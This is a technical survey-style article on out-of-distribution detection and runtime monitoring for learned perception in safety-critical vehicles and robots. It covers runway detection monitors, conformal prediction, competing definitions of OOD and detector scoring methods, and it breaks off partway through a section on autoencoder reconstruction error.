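# Out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical perception and control, and what its alarms say about safety

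## Learned components in physical systems and the monitors that watch them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a system is running, that an input did not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Engineers use it as a safeguard in cars, aircraft and robots with learned components, such as object detectors or steering policies, whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written as rules. A learned component returns an output for every input and can assign high confidence to an output that is badly wrong. The detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, so that a simpler system can take over. Researchers disagree on how well these alarms indicate danger.

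### The closed loop

An autonomous vehicle repeats a cycle many times a second. A sensor records the world, a perception component uses the recording to estimate what is where, a planner and a controller turn the estimate into commands, and actuators carry out the commands. In some systems, a single learned policy replaces the middle steps and maps sensor readings straight to commands. Either way, the vehicle's movement changes what the sensor records next, which engineers call closed-loop operation.

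Landing an aircraft by camera, for example, involves three stages of perception, which Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. An object detector finds the runway and crops the image around it. A second network locates features within the crop, such as the runway's four corners. A geometric calculation then finds the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose). Errors carry through to later stages, so pose estimation becomes unreliable if the crop leaves fewer than three corners visible.

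In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built and tested the first stage. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all taken from inside a cone that reaches three nautical miles out and four degrees to either side. The cone was part of their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some taken from outside the cone, the detector got about 20 percent wrong. The test was strict because a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 70 percent (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover).

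*FalconWing* (2025) tests closed-loop control of a small fixed-wing aircraft that lands using camera images. In simulation, all ten landings succeeded, with a mean sideways deviation of 0.37 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a controller given the aircraft's true state.

Using a learned component in a control loop also changes the statistics of its inputs. Training shuffles images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a vehicle on one trip may meet only one kind, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. An error caused by the weather can therefore recur frame after frame. The inputs also depend on how the vehicle moves, so a drone whose engineers collected data in slow, cautious flight will meet unfamiliar situations once it flies aggressively. Even a controller that is provably safe under perfect perception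 loses that guarantee once a learned component supplies its estimates, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes. For instance, fog can corrupt lane detection and cause a car to drift out of its lane.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system in operation and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors largely by what they observe. Some examine the input before the learned component processes it. Others examine the component's internal activations, or check its outputs for suspicious behavior, such as an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames. Still others compare the output with data from a different sensor, such as a laser scanner. Monitors that predate learned perception apply simple rules to the system's state,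 such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle.

Dario and colleagues added three monitors to their runway detector. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone. The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them falls at the extremes of the training data. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for inputs that this particular model gets wrong by comparing activations in the network's last layer with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

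A monitor can also use knowledge of the physical world. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that satellite navigation uses to find faulty satellites. Its network predicts the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for it. The monitor finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners, projects the real runway's corners back into the image from that pose, and adds up the squared mismatches, each scaled by its predicted standard deviation. If the network's errors follow the distribution it predicts, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, so an improbably large sum triggers the alarm. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check caught the error because no possible pose fits such a runway. The check can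 miss errors that shift all the corners together, because a wrong pose may then fit them perfectly.

An alarm triggers the fallback, a simpler action or controller that takes over. A landing aircraft, for example, could abandon its approach and climb away. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is one of several designs that pair the learned layer with a simpler safety layer whose behaviour engineers can verify. Such a layer is hard to build when the task needs learned vision, and Ferreira and colleagues observe that systems then often default to returning control to a human driver or braking hard. The human may react too slowly, and hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. Milder responses include removing haze from the image and switching to a backup sensor. Because a robot must always do something, Sinha and colleagues want designers to certify that the fallback adds no new hazard. For example,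 a drone that lands after an alarm should not land on a busy road. A system that always falls back is useless, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* excludes permanent braking as a trivial solution.

### Hazard, harm, safety property, violation

Safety engineers use *harm* to mean injury to people, and often damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. An aircraft sinking towards the grass beside the runway is in a hazardous state, and harm occurs if it crashes.

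A *safety property* is a checkable requirement on the system's behaviour, and a *violation* is any occasion when the system breaks it. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this goal into a property that a monitor can check at every instant, namely that the braking distance stays below the distance to the nearest obstacle the laser detects. For landing, a simple property is that the wheels touch down within the runway's edges. A violation may cause no harm, for example if the person in front of the robot steps aside, and harm can occur without a violation if the engineers left the relevant danger out of the property.

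Safety properties are harder to translate into checks on camera data. Raw pixel values don't indicate whether a collision is imminent, and a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a car, so a vehicle that stopped for every laser echo would hardly move. The property has to refer to concepts such as "pedestrian" or "runway edge", which often only the learned component can identify. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

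### Measuring a monitor

Every measure of a monitor depends on which event the monitor ought to catch. The event may be an unfamiliar input, a wrong output or a violation, and one monitor can do well on unfamiliar inputs and badly on violations. Once the event is fixed:

- *Recall* is the share of events that raise an alarm.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
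- *Precision* is the share of alarms that coincide with an event.

The results for the runway monitors treat a wrong detector output as the event. The counts are the published proportions scaled to 1,000 images, of which the detector got 202 wrong and 798 right. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| Monitor (Dario and colleagues) | Wrong images caught | Good images rejected | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
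|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 159 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| OMS | 40 | 66 | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The model gets about 20 percent of the images wrong, so an alarm that went off at random would have a precision of about 20 percent. The OOD monitor's precision is 21 percent, which makes its alarms close to worthless as a sign of error. Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the images the model gets wrong and reject nearly two in five of those it gets right.

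A monitor's precision falls as the events it detects become rarer. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and one input in a thousand is bad. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so under 2 percent of its alarms are correct. At 30 camera frames a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate means 90 false alarms a minute on average, unless the monitor pools evidence over time.

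Most detectors produce a score, and the engineer picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score across all thresholds. When the event is unfamiliarity, AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The *false alarm rate at 95% recall* is the share of familiar inputs the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Some papers instead report recall at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of valid inputs, and the two figures are not interchangeable.

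*Lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the violation, and it must be long enough for the fallback to prevent the violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in two seconds, so a collision alarm with less than two seconds of lead time comes too late for braking to prevent the impact.

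### Conformal prediction

Several kinds of monitor rely on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin with a stated chance of holding. For example, to set a margin for the detector's estimate of the runway's left edge, an engineer runs the detector on images held out of training and records how many pixels each estimate missed by. Nine images might give errors, in ascending order, of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 16 pixels.

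For *n* held-out errors and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin *q* is the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) states the same rule as a quantile. With nine errors and α = 0.2, *k* is 8 and the margin is 10 pixels. The coverage statement is then

P(|true edge − estimated edge| ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α,

or in this case: on a tenth image, the true edge lies within 10 pixels of the estimate with a probability of at least 80 percent.

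*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof, which uses a counting argument. Nine old errors divide the number line into ten gaps, and the new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eight of these gaps lie below 10 pixels. For α = 0.05, *k* is 10, but the sample has only nine errors, so the only valid margin is infinite.

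The coverage guarantee does not require a good detector. It does require the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the old and new data points leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). If the nine images show clear days and the tenth shows haze, the assumption fails and 80 percent coverage is no longer guaranteed. In practice, the held-out errors must be representative of those the system meets in deployment (*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, 2026). This takes some care in a closed loop, because the frames of one approach share a runway, a sky and a camera, and so behave differently from a shuffled pool of frames from many airports. The guarantee is also an average, so a margin can hold on nearly every easy image, fail on most of the hard ones, and still reach 80 percent overall.

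Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to all four sides of the runway box, allotting each side a quarter of the tolerated failure rate. Their plain detectors scored about 97 percent on the usual accuracy measure but only about 1 percent on a version that also requires the box to enclose the whole runway. With α = 0.3 and average margins of 7 to 12 pixels, the widened boxes enclosed the whole runway in 74 to 77 percent of cases. A landing system would need a much higher rate, which would require larger boxes.

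### From an unfamiliar input to harm

An alarm about an unfamiliar input bears on safety because the input can lead to a wrong output, the wrong output to a violation, and the violation to harm. Each step may fail to lead to the next. A model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and a wrong output may change nothing, as when a car's detector labels a tree as a street lamp. Sinha and colleagues contrast a drone that misses a distant bird of an unknown breed with one that misses a nearby tree, which is more familiar than the bird but more likely to cause a collision. As a hypothetical example, if half of all unfamiliar inputs gave wrong outputs and one in twenty of those outputs led to a violation, one unfamiliar input in forty would lead to a violation by this route. Familiar inputs can also lead to violations and harm, because models make mistakes on ordinary data too.

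One view is that unfamiliarity is still a usable early warning. A monitor can compute it immediately, without knowing the right answer and before anything acts on the output. It covers dangers that nobody listed in advance, which is useful because designers cannot identify every feature of the world that affects a learned component. It also applies where other safeguards are weakest. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network's own uncertainty estimates can be trusted only on data to which the model generalises well, and the guarantees behind conformal margins no longer hold when the data change.

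The opposing position is that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor indicator of danger. Ferreira and colleagues write that not all OOD data are dangerous and not all in-distribution data are safe, and they want researchers to judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong predictions. Sinha and colleagues consider even a good estimate of where a model is reliable only a first step, because the consequences of an error depend on the rest of the system and its state when the error occurs.

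Both camps can find support in the runway experiment. Dario and colleagues also corrupted their test images. Mild Gaussian noise raised the detector's error rate to 32 percent, and the OOD monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8 percent of the images, including almost all of those the detector had handled correctly, so rejecting every image would have worked as well. Under a medium level of frosted blur, the error rate nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 percent, while the share of images the monitor rejected stayed at 19 percent. The monitor was deliberately simple, so these results don't show that better ones would fail in the same way. Dario and colleagues defend the heavy rejection by arguing that such corruptions are rare in practice, and they recommend using the OOD monitor as a first filter, with the OMS monitor behind it for finer decisions. Three of them (Guérin, Delmas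 and Guiochet) also argued in the survey for judging monitors by the errors they catch, so a researcher can hold much of both positions. The remaining disagreement is over how often unfamiliarity and danger coincide in the conditions a given system meets, and how many needless fallbacks its operators can accept.

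## What counts as out of distribution

To count how often unfamiliar inputs are dangerous, researchers need a test for unfamiliarity, and they have not agreed on one. Sinha and colleagues observe that papers often leave the definition implicit and that it changes with the application. The usual definition is that an OOD input did not come from the training distribution, but nobody can check this for a single input. A distribution specifies how often each possible input occurs, so the same photograph of a runway could have come from the training distribution or from many others. In practice, researchers use more concrete criteria: low density under the training distribution, a position outside its support, membership of a different dataset, or poor accuracy on a set of inputs. These criteria give different results on hard cases.

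### Low density

The density p(x) describes how much probability the training distribution places around an input x. It seems natural to call x OOD when p(x) is small. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a counterexample in which each input is a single number. The training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data follow a much narrower one, say with standard deviation 0.1. The average log density of the data under the training distribution is

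E[log p(X)] = −½ log 2π − ½ E[X²],

which comes to −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the new data. The new data therefore look more typical than the training data themselves, and a detector that rejects low densities would accept nearly all of them.

The same thing happens with photographs. Zhang and Wischik discuss a density model that Nalisnick and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The model assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 photographs that were not used to fit it. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the house numbers having roughly the same mean and a smaller variance, like the narrow bell curve.

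Another difficulty is that, in high dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the point where the density is highest. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each independently followed the standard bell curve, the density would be highest where all of them equal zero, but nearly all samples would lie in a thin shell about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072).

Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a test for outliers, meaning inputs that are rare under the training distribution. They use OOD for something else, namely inputs from a specified other distribution. Given that distribution, the best test score is the likelihood ratio LR = p_out(x)/p_in(x). If a share α of all inputs comes from the other distribution, the probability that x does is

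P(out | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α · LR)).

In the bell-curve example, LR peaks at 10, at x = 0. If one input in a hundred comes from the narrow curve, even an input at x = 0 has only a 9 percent chance of being OOD. The definition is clear, but it requires engineers to write down the distribution of everything unfamiliar that a car might meet. They can't do that, so they have to choose a substitute distribution.

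### Outside the support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it can produce data. Theorists find this concept convenient. For example, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) analyses *far-OOD* detection, which assumes that the supports of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are some distance apart. But the concept fits real sensors badly. A bell curve's support is the whole number line, so no number lies outside it. Similarly, if camera noise can push any pixel to any value, no image lies outside the support.

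Engineers also never observe the support, only a finite sample from it. One possible boundary around the sample is its *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A model interpolates for inputs inside the hull and extrapolates for inputs outside it. In high dimensions, however, almost every new input lies outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points, which is 11 trillion for *d* = 100. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), this happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, so even fresh draws from the training distribution require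 extrapolation.

Test images can fall outside the convex hull of the training images even in a trained network's features, which might be expected to represent images more simply than pixels do. Balestriero and colleagues passed CIFAR images through a pretrained network and kept a random selection of its 512 features. With 10 features, 92 percent of the test images lay inside the hull, but only 21 percent did with 20 features and none did with 30. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, both in pixel space and in the 64 features just before a trained network's final layer.

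Networks classify these test images well, so whether an input lies inside or outside the hull doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. The pixel-by-pixel average of two runway photographs from the training set lies inside the hull by definition, but it is a double exposure that no working camera would produce. Yousefzadeh suggests considering how far outside the hull an input lies. The farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the two most distant points of the hull were 13,621 units apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as when a shoe classifier receives a liver scan. The distinction is sensible, but it replaces a sharp boundary with a judgement about distance.

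Distance from the training data can also be misleading. In a toy problem from *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the right answer depends on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π. The training points cover 0.61 of one period. Among queries far beyond them, 56 percent have a value of u that is a whole number of periods away from one the training data covered, so the data and the repetition together determine the answer. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest training point still abstained on all of these queries. There is a case for abstaining, because data that cover less than one period can't confirm that the pattern repeats.

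### A different dataset

In most experiments, researchers avoid the geometry by counting held-out test images as in-distribution and images from another dataset, or altered copies of the test images, as OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) identifies three ideas of OOD behind these choices: novelty (the image shows something outside the model's classes), covariate shift, and adversarial attack (someone has altered the image to make the model fail).

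Dataset membership is easy to check but can be a poor test of whether an image is out of distribution. Dario and colleagues ran their runway experiment on LARD, a public dataset for landing by camera. None of the 79 test runways appeared in training, yet by the usual convention the test images count as in-distribution. They left out LARD's real footage, although it belongs to the same dataset, because their detector was trained only on synthetic images.

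Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, question the practical relevance of treating different datasets as OOD. They want OOD to be defined by differences in meaning within a stated context, such as object recognition. Human judgement is an obvious way to identify these differences, and one benchmark for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) kept only images that two annotators had independently marked as OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that such a benchmark leaves out borderline cases.

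### Four kinds of shift

Datasets can differ in several ways, and the kind of difference affects what a detector could flag. Let x be an input and y the correct answer. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). The examples of covariate, label and concept shift below come from Sinha and colleagues.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
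|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How inputs look | The correct answer for each input | A delivery drone learned to see from daytime images and now flies at night |
| Label | How often each answer is correct | How each class looks | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept | The relation between input and answer | Possibly the inputs themselves | A drone's actuators wear out, so its learned model mispredicts how it will move |
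| Semantic | What the inputs contain | The model's list of classes | A car's detector that knows cars, cyclists and pedestrians meets a horse and cart |

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the same condition and notes that researchers generally produce covariate-shifted samples by transforming training images.

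Under label shift, each image can look ordinary while the best guess about what it shows changes. Suppose pedestrians made up 1 percent of the training examples, and half of all blurry shapes of a certain kind were pedestrians. If pedestrians make up 5 percent of examples in the new country, 84 percent of those shapes will be pedestrians, and a detector that still reports 50 percent will be wrong. Concept shift can be even harder to notice. If worn actuators respond differently to the same state and command, a monitor that checks only those inputs can't detect the change.

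Dario and colleagues count new attributes of known classes and unusual interactions between objects as semantic shift, as well as new classes. An overturned lorry would count, though a detector might still correctly label it a lorry. If an object's class is missing from a classifier's list, the classifier has no correct label to choose.

### Where a brightened image becomes OOD

Guérin and colleagues show that the boundary is hard to place even for one simple covariate shift. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and classified them with ResNet-34, a standard image network.

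| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

Nothing in this sequence marks the point where OOD begins. At factor 2, the network has lost 13 percentage points but still classifies four in five images correctly. At factor 4, it is wrong most of the time but still nearly four times as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. Individual images don't follow the averages. The network recognised one cat at all four levels and misclassified one frog at its original brightness. One dog has faded so much at factor 4 that Guérin and colleagues ask whether it is still a dog. If it isn't, the brightening has changed the correct label, and the shift is no longer purely covariate.

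Their least ambiguous definition counts a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has set. With a threshold of 90 percent, OOD begins between factors 1 and 2. With a threshold of 80 percent, it begins between factors 2 and 3, because accuracy at factor 2 is 80.4 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, it begins between factors 3 and 4.

This definition applies to sets of images, so it can't classify a single image. If one image in five in a batch has a brightness factor of 4 and the rest are originals, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.937 + 0.2 × 0.379 = 0.825, and the batch meets an 80 percent threshold. With half of each, the expected accuracy is 0.658 and the batch fails. The same overexposed photograph can therefore belong to an acceptable set or an OOD one, depending on the other images. Whether a set is OOD also depends on the model. The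 runway detector got about a fifth of its ordinary test images wrong, so a 90 percent threshold would make that entire test set OOD. Guérin and colleagues consider the definition useful for tracking whether performance drops over time, which is a different task from deciding whether to trust the current frame.

### Design domain, training distribution and model scope

Much of the confusion comes from running three regions of the input space together. The operational design domain (ODD) contains the inputs that fit the conditions engineers specified. The in-distribution region contains the inputs that the training distribution produces. The model scope contains the inputs on which a particular model is correct. Guérin and colleagues define it as

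D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the true answer. If engineers retrain the network, the model scope changes, even though the ODD and the training data may stay as they were.

The runway system shows how much these regions can differ. Its ODD requires the aircraft to be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway, which must be fully visible and have distinctive markings, in clear daylight without adverse weather. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 images in LARD's training set against the cone requirement alone and found that only 7,868, about 64 percent, met it. They discarded the rest before training. If they had trained on the whole set, more than a third of the images that counted as in-distribution would have been outside the ODD. The ODD also extends beyond the training data, because it admits any runway with suitable markings and the final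 training set covered 22.

The model scope followed neither boundary closely. On the ordinary test images, the detector was right on about 78 percent of those outside the cone and 80 percent of those inside it, as calculated from the published proportions. Leaving the ODD in this sense barely affected its accuracy, although the comparison covers only position and attitude.

Dario and colleagues draw a tidier distinction, reserving "OOD" for inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. They treat the training distribution as lying within the ODD because aviation authorities recommend collecting data that represent the ODD. Under these definitions, an aircraft five degrees to the side of the runway violates the ODD, while an unusual-looking runway seen from a permitted position is OOD. In their experiment, however, the ODD monitor had no weather data, so the OOD monitor had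 to detect fog, even though fog violates the ODD's weather condition. The division of tasks between the monitors therefore depends partly on which sensors the aircraft carries.

### Single inputs, populations and sequences

Sinha and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to combine under the term OOD. The first, *distributional shift*, is whether conditions have changed across a population of inputs, and how that affects a statistic such as the model's average error. The second, *functional uncertainty*, is whether a particular model's output for a particular input is reliable. A model can be unreliable on a rare input even when the test and training distributions are the same, because a finite training set may have contained too few similar examples. It can also handle many inputs from a shifted population well. Functional uncertainty depends on what the output is used for,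 so engineers could measure it by a drone's landing performance instead of a generic error score.

Neither question applies neatly to a vehicle in operation, because its inputs arrive in sequence. Camera frames violate the standard assumption that inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, the weather often lasts for a whole trip, and in a closed loop the vehicle's own movement affects the next frame.

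The correlation between consecutive frames greatly affects any definition of OOD. Suppose a tenth of the training trips were in fog and the rest in sunshine. If the 300 frames from ten seconds of driving at 30 frames a second were independent draws from the training pool, the chance that all would be foggy is 1 in 10^300, and that all would be sunny, about 2 in 10^14. On real trips, the weather rarely changes within ten seconds, so the chances are about 10 and 90 percent. A statistical test that assumed independence would classify practically every trip as OOD, including the sunny ones, even though every frame resembles thousands of training images.

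Treating frames as independent also overstates how much the training data cover. Dario and colleagues trained on 6,410 images, but these show only 22 runways. They split their images between training and validation by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked information between the two sets.

Safety often depends on the sequence of inputs. Sinha and colleagues point out that a system may tolerate sporadic errors but not the consistent ones that a lasting shift produces, and they ask how many missed detections in a row would cause a failure. They consider detecting harmful shifts during a run, without assuming independence, a largely open problem.

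### Redefining the term or dropping it

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the term's ambiguity is risky because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticise defining OOD as any difference in distribution and separate four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also provide a template for stating the scope of the shift a study covers, so that the term would stay in use but always with a qualifier.

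Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls the term "out of distribution" a misnomer. His example is a runway image with an eagle in one corner. If the training data contained no eagles, the image could not have come from the training distribution, yet one would expect the model to handle it. Valentin's definition imagines retraining the model many times with different random seeds, architectures or samples of the data. An input is in-distribution if a true answer exists, the models' predictions are close to one another, and their uncertainty estimates are very likely to be well calibrated (predictions made with 90 percent confidence, for example, are right 90 percent of the time). Listing the permitted conditions instead doesn't help much, since one can always add another, and one could learn little about the model's performance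 from even a complete list.

Under this definition, the eagle image should pass, and a picture of a cat fails because it has no runway position to estimate. The definition can also be applied to new combinations of familiar features, such as a wet runway and a low sun that the training data contained only separately. One weakness, which Valentin acknowledges, is that similar models can agree far from the training data and all be wrong. Another is that calibration is a property of many predictions, so the definition again assigns a property of sets to a single input.

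Guérin and colleagues would stop using OOD as the standard for judging monitors. In their view it was always a proxy for the model's errors, which researchers can count directly if they have labelled test data. They want to change how monitors are evaluated, since the same algorithm can serve as an OOD detector or an out-of-model-scope (OMS) detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue instead that the popular detectors built on classifiers are unsuited to finding OOD inputs.

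Dario and colleagues, three of whom worked on the proposal to switch to OMS, still keep OOD as a separate category. They limit it to monitors that examine the input data, and they move monitors that use a network's activations or outputs to the OMS category. An alarm based on a network's activations might reflect a strange input or an error on an ordinary one, and a monitor that examines only the input avoids that ambiguity. They also note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency stresses the need for OOD monitoring.

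They describe the three kinds of monitor as complementary, but their experimental case for keeping the OOD monitor is mixed. On ordinary test images, adding it to the other two caught about 23 more errors per thousand images but also rejected 108 more good images. Random rejection would have done about as well, since roughly 18 percent of the images that had passed the other two monitors were errors. The results on corrupted images support their case better, because the OMS monitor depends on the same network that the corruption disrupts. Under medium brightening, the OMS monitor caught only 28 percent of the detector's errors. The OOD monitor caught nearly all of them, but it did so by rejecting almost every image, as it had with the noisy images.

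## How detectors score an input and how well they find unfamiliar ones

An OOD detector has to give each input a score, whichever definition of OOD its designers use. Most published detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning that engineers add them to a trained network without changing its parameters. The score may come from the network's outputs, its internal activations, or a second model that has learned what familiar inputs look like. Standard benchmarks treat all of these as OOD detectors, including those that Dario and colleagues class as OMS monitors, and test whether they can tell one dataset from another.

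### Scores from a classifier's outputs

An image classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, scores an input by the highest probability the network gives to any class, called the *maximum softmax probability*. It raises an alarm when this score is low, on the assumption that a network spreads its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar.

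The *energy* detector uses the same logits differently. Its score is

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j),

and it raises an alarm when the energy is high, or equivalently when the log-sum-exp (the same expression without the minus sign) is low.

The energy detector can separate two images that the softmax detector scores equally. Suppose a classifier for cars, cyclists and pedestrians gives one image the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (8, 5, 4). For the first image, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the maximum softmax probability is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. The second image's logits are all higher by 4, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor. That factor cancels in the division, so the probability is again 0.936. The energy detector uses the log-sum-exp, which is 4.07 for the first image and 8.07 for the second. If the engineer requires a log-sum-exp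 of at least 6, the energy detector rejects the first image and accepts the second.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their overall size. That size can help detect unfamiliar images if familiar ones tend to produce larger logits, but training does not guarantee that they will.

Many later detectors modify this method. One uses the largest logit as the score (4 and 8 in the example). ODIN divides the logits by a constant, called a temperature, and slightly perturbs the input before scoring it. ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the activations in a late layer, for instance by clipping the largest ones or removing small ones, and compute a score from the resulting logits.

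### Distances between features

Just before a classifier computes its logits, it represents the image as a list of activations, often several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Feature-based detectors treat this list as a point in space and measure its distance from the points produced by the training images.

The *Mahalanobis* detector summarises the training points by the mean μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. For an input with features h(x), the score is

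s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The covariance matrix rescales each direction by its usual variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a point 3 units from the nearest mean scores 3²/1² = 9 along the less variable feature but only 3²/3² = 1 along the more variable one. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out that this works well only if each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud and the clouds have similar shapes, which may not be true of real features. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all classes together, so that directions in which all images vary count for less.

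The *nearest-neighbour* detector makes no assumption about the shape a class takes in feature space. It scores a new input by the distance from its feature vector to the *k*-th closest training vector, usually after scaling every vector to length 1. It can fit a class whose features form a crescent or several separate clumps, but it has to keep the training features in memory and search them for every new input.

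### Boxes around activations

Box monitors are a compromise between these approaches. For a group of training images, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of each activation. These limits define a box with one dimension per activation. If three training images gave the activations (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), the box would run from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 4 to 6 in the second.

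The original method only checks whether a new input falls inside a box for its predicted class. Yahiaoui and colleagues turn this check into two graded scores. The *exceedance count* is the number of activations outside their limits, and the *exceedance distance* is the sum of how far outside they are. An input with activations (3.5, 5) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.5, while one with (3.5, 9) has a count of 2 and a distance of 3.5. If a class has several boxes, the score comes from the box that fits best.

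One box around a whole class would contain a lot of empty space, so the method first divides each class's training images into clusters. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of images, or about 70 for a class of 5,000. When the classifier is unsure of the class, they average the scores for all classes, weighting each by its softmax probability.

They also extended the boxes to earlier layers, where the activations at each position in the image describe edges and textures. Limiting each position separately would make the monitor react whenever an object moved across the frame, so for each channel they record only the minimum, the maximum and the fraction of positions where it is active. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, monitoring three convolutional layers as well as the penultimate one raised AUROC from 83.5 to 90.0 percent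 on very different images, but lowered it from 79.6 to 77.1 percent on similar-looking images of new classes. An unfamiliar animal has much the same edges and fur as a familiar one, so the extra limits add noise without helping to separate them.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood

A detector can also use a separate model trained only on familiar inputs, which is convenient when the main network steers a car and has no classes. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a variational autoencoder, which produces a distribution over codes. The monitor draws several codes, rebuilds the image from each and computes the squared error

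α_k = ‖x − x′_k‖²,

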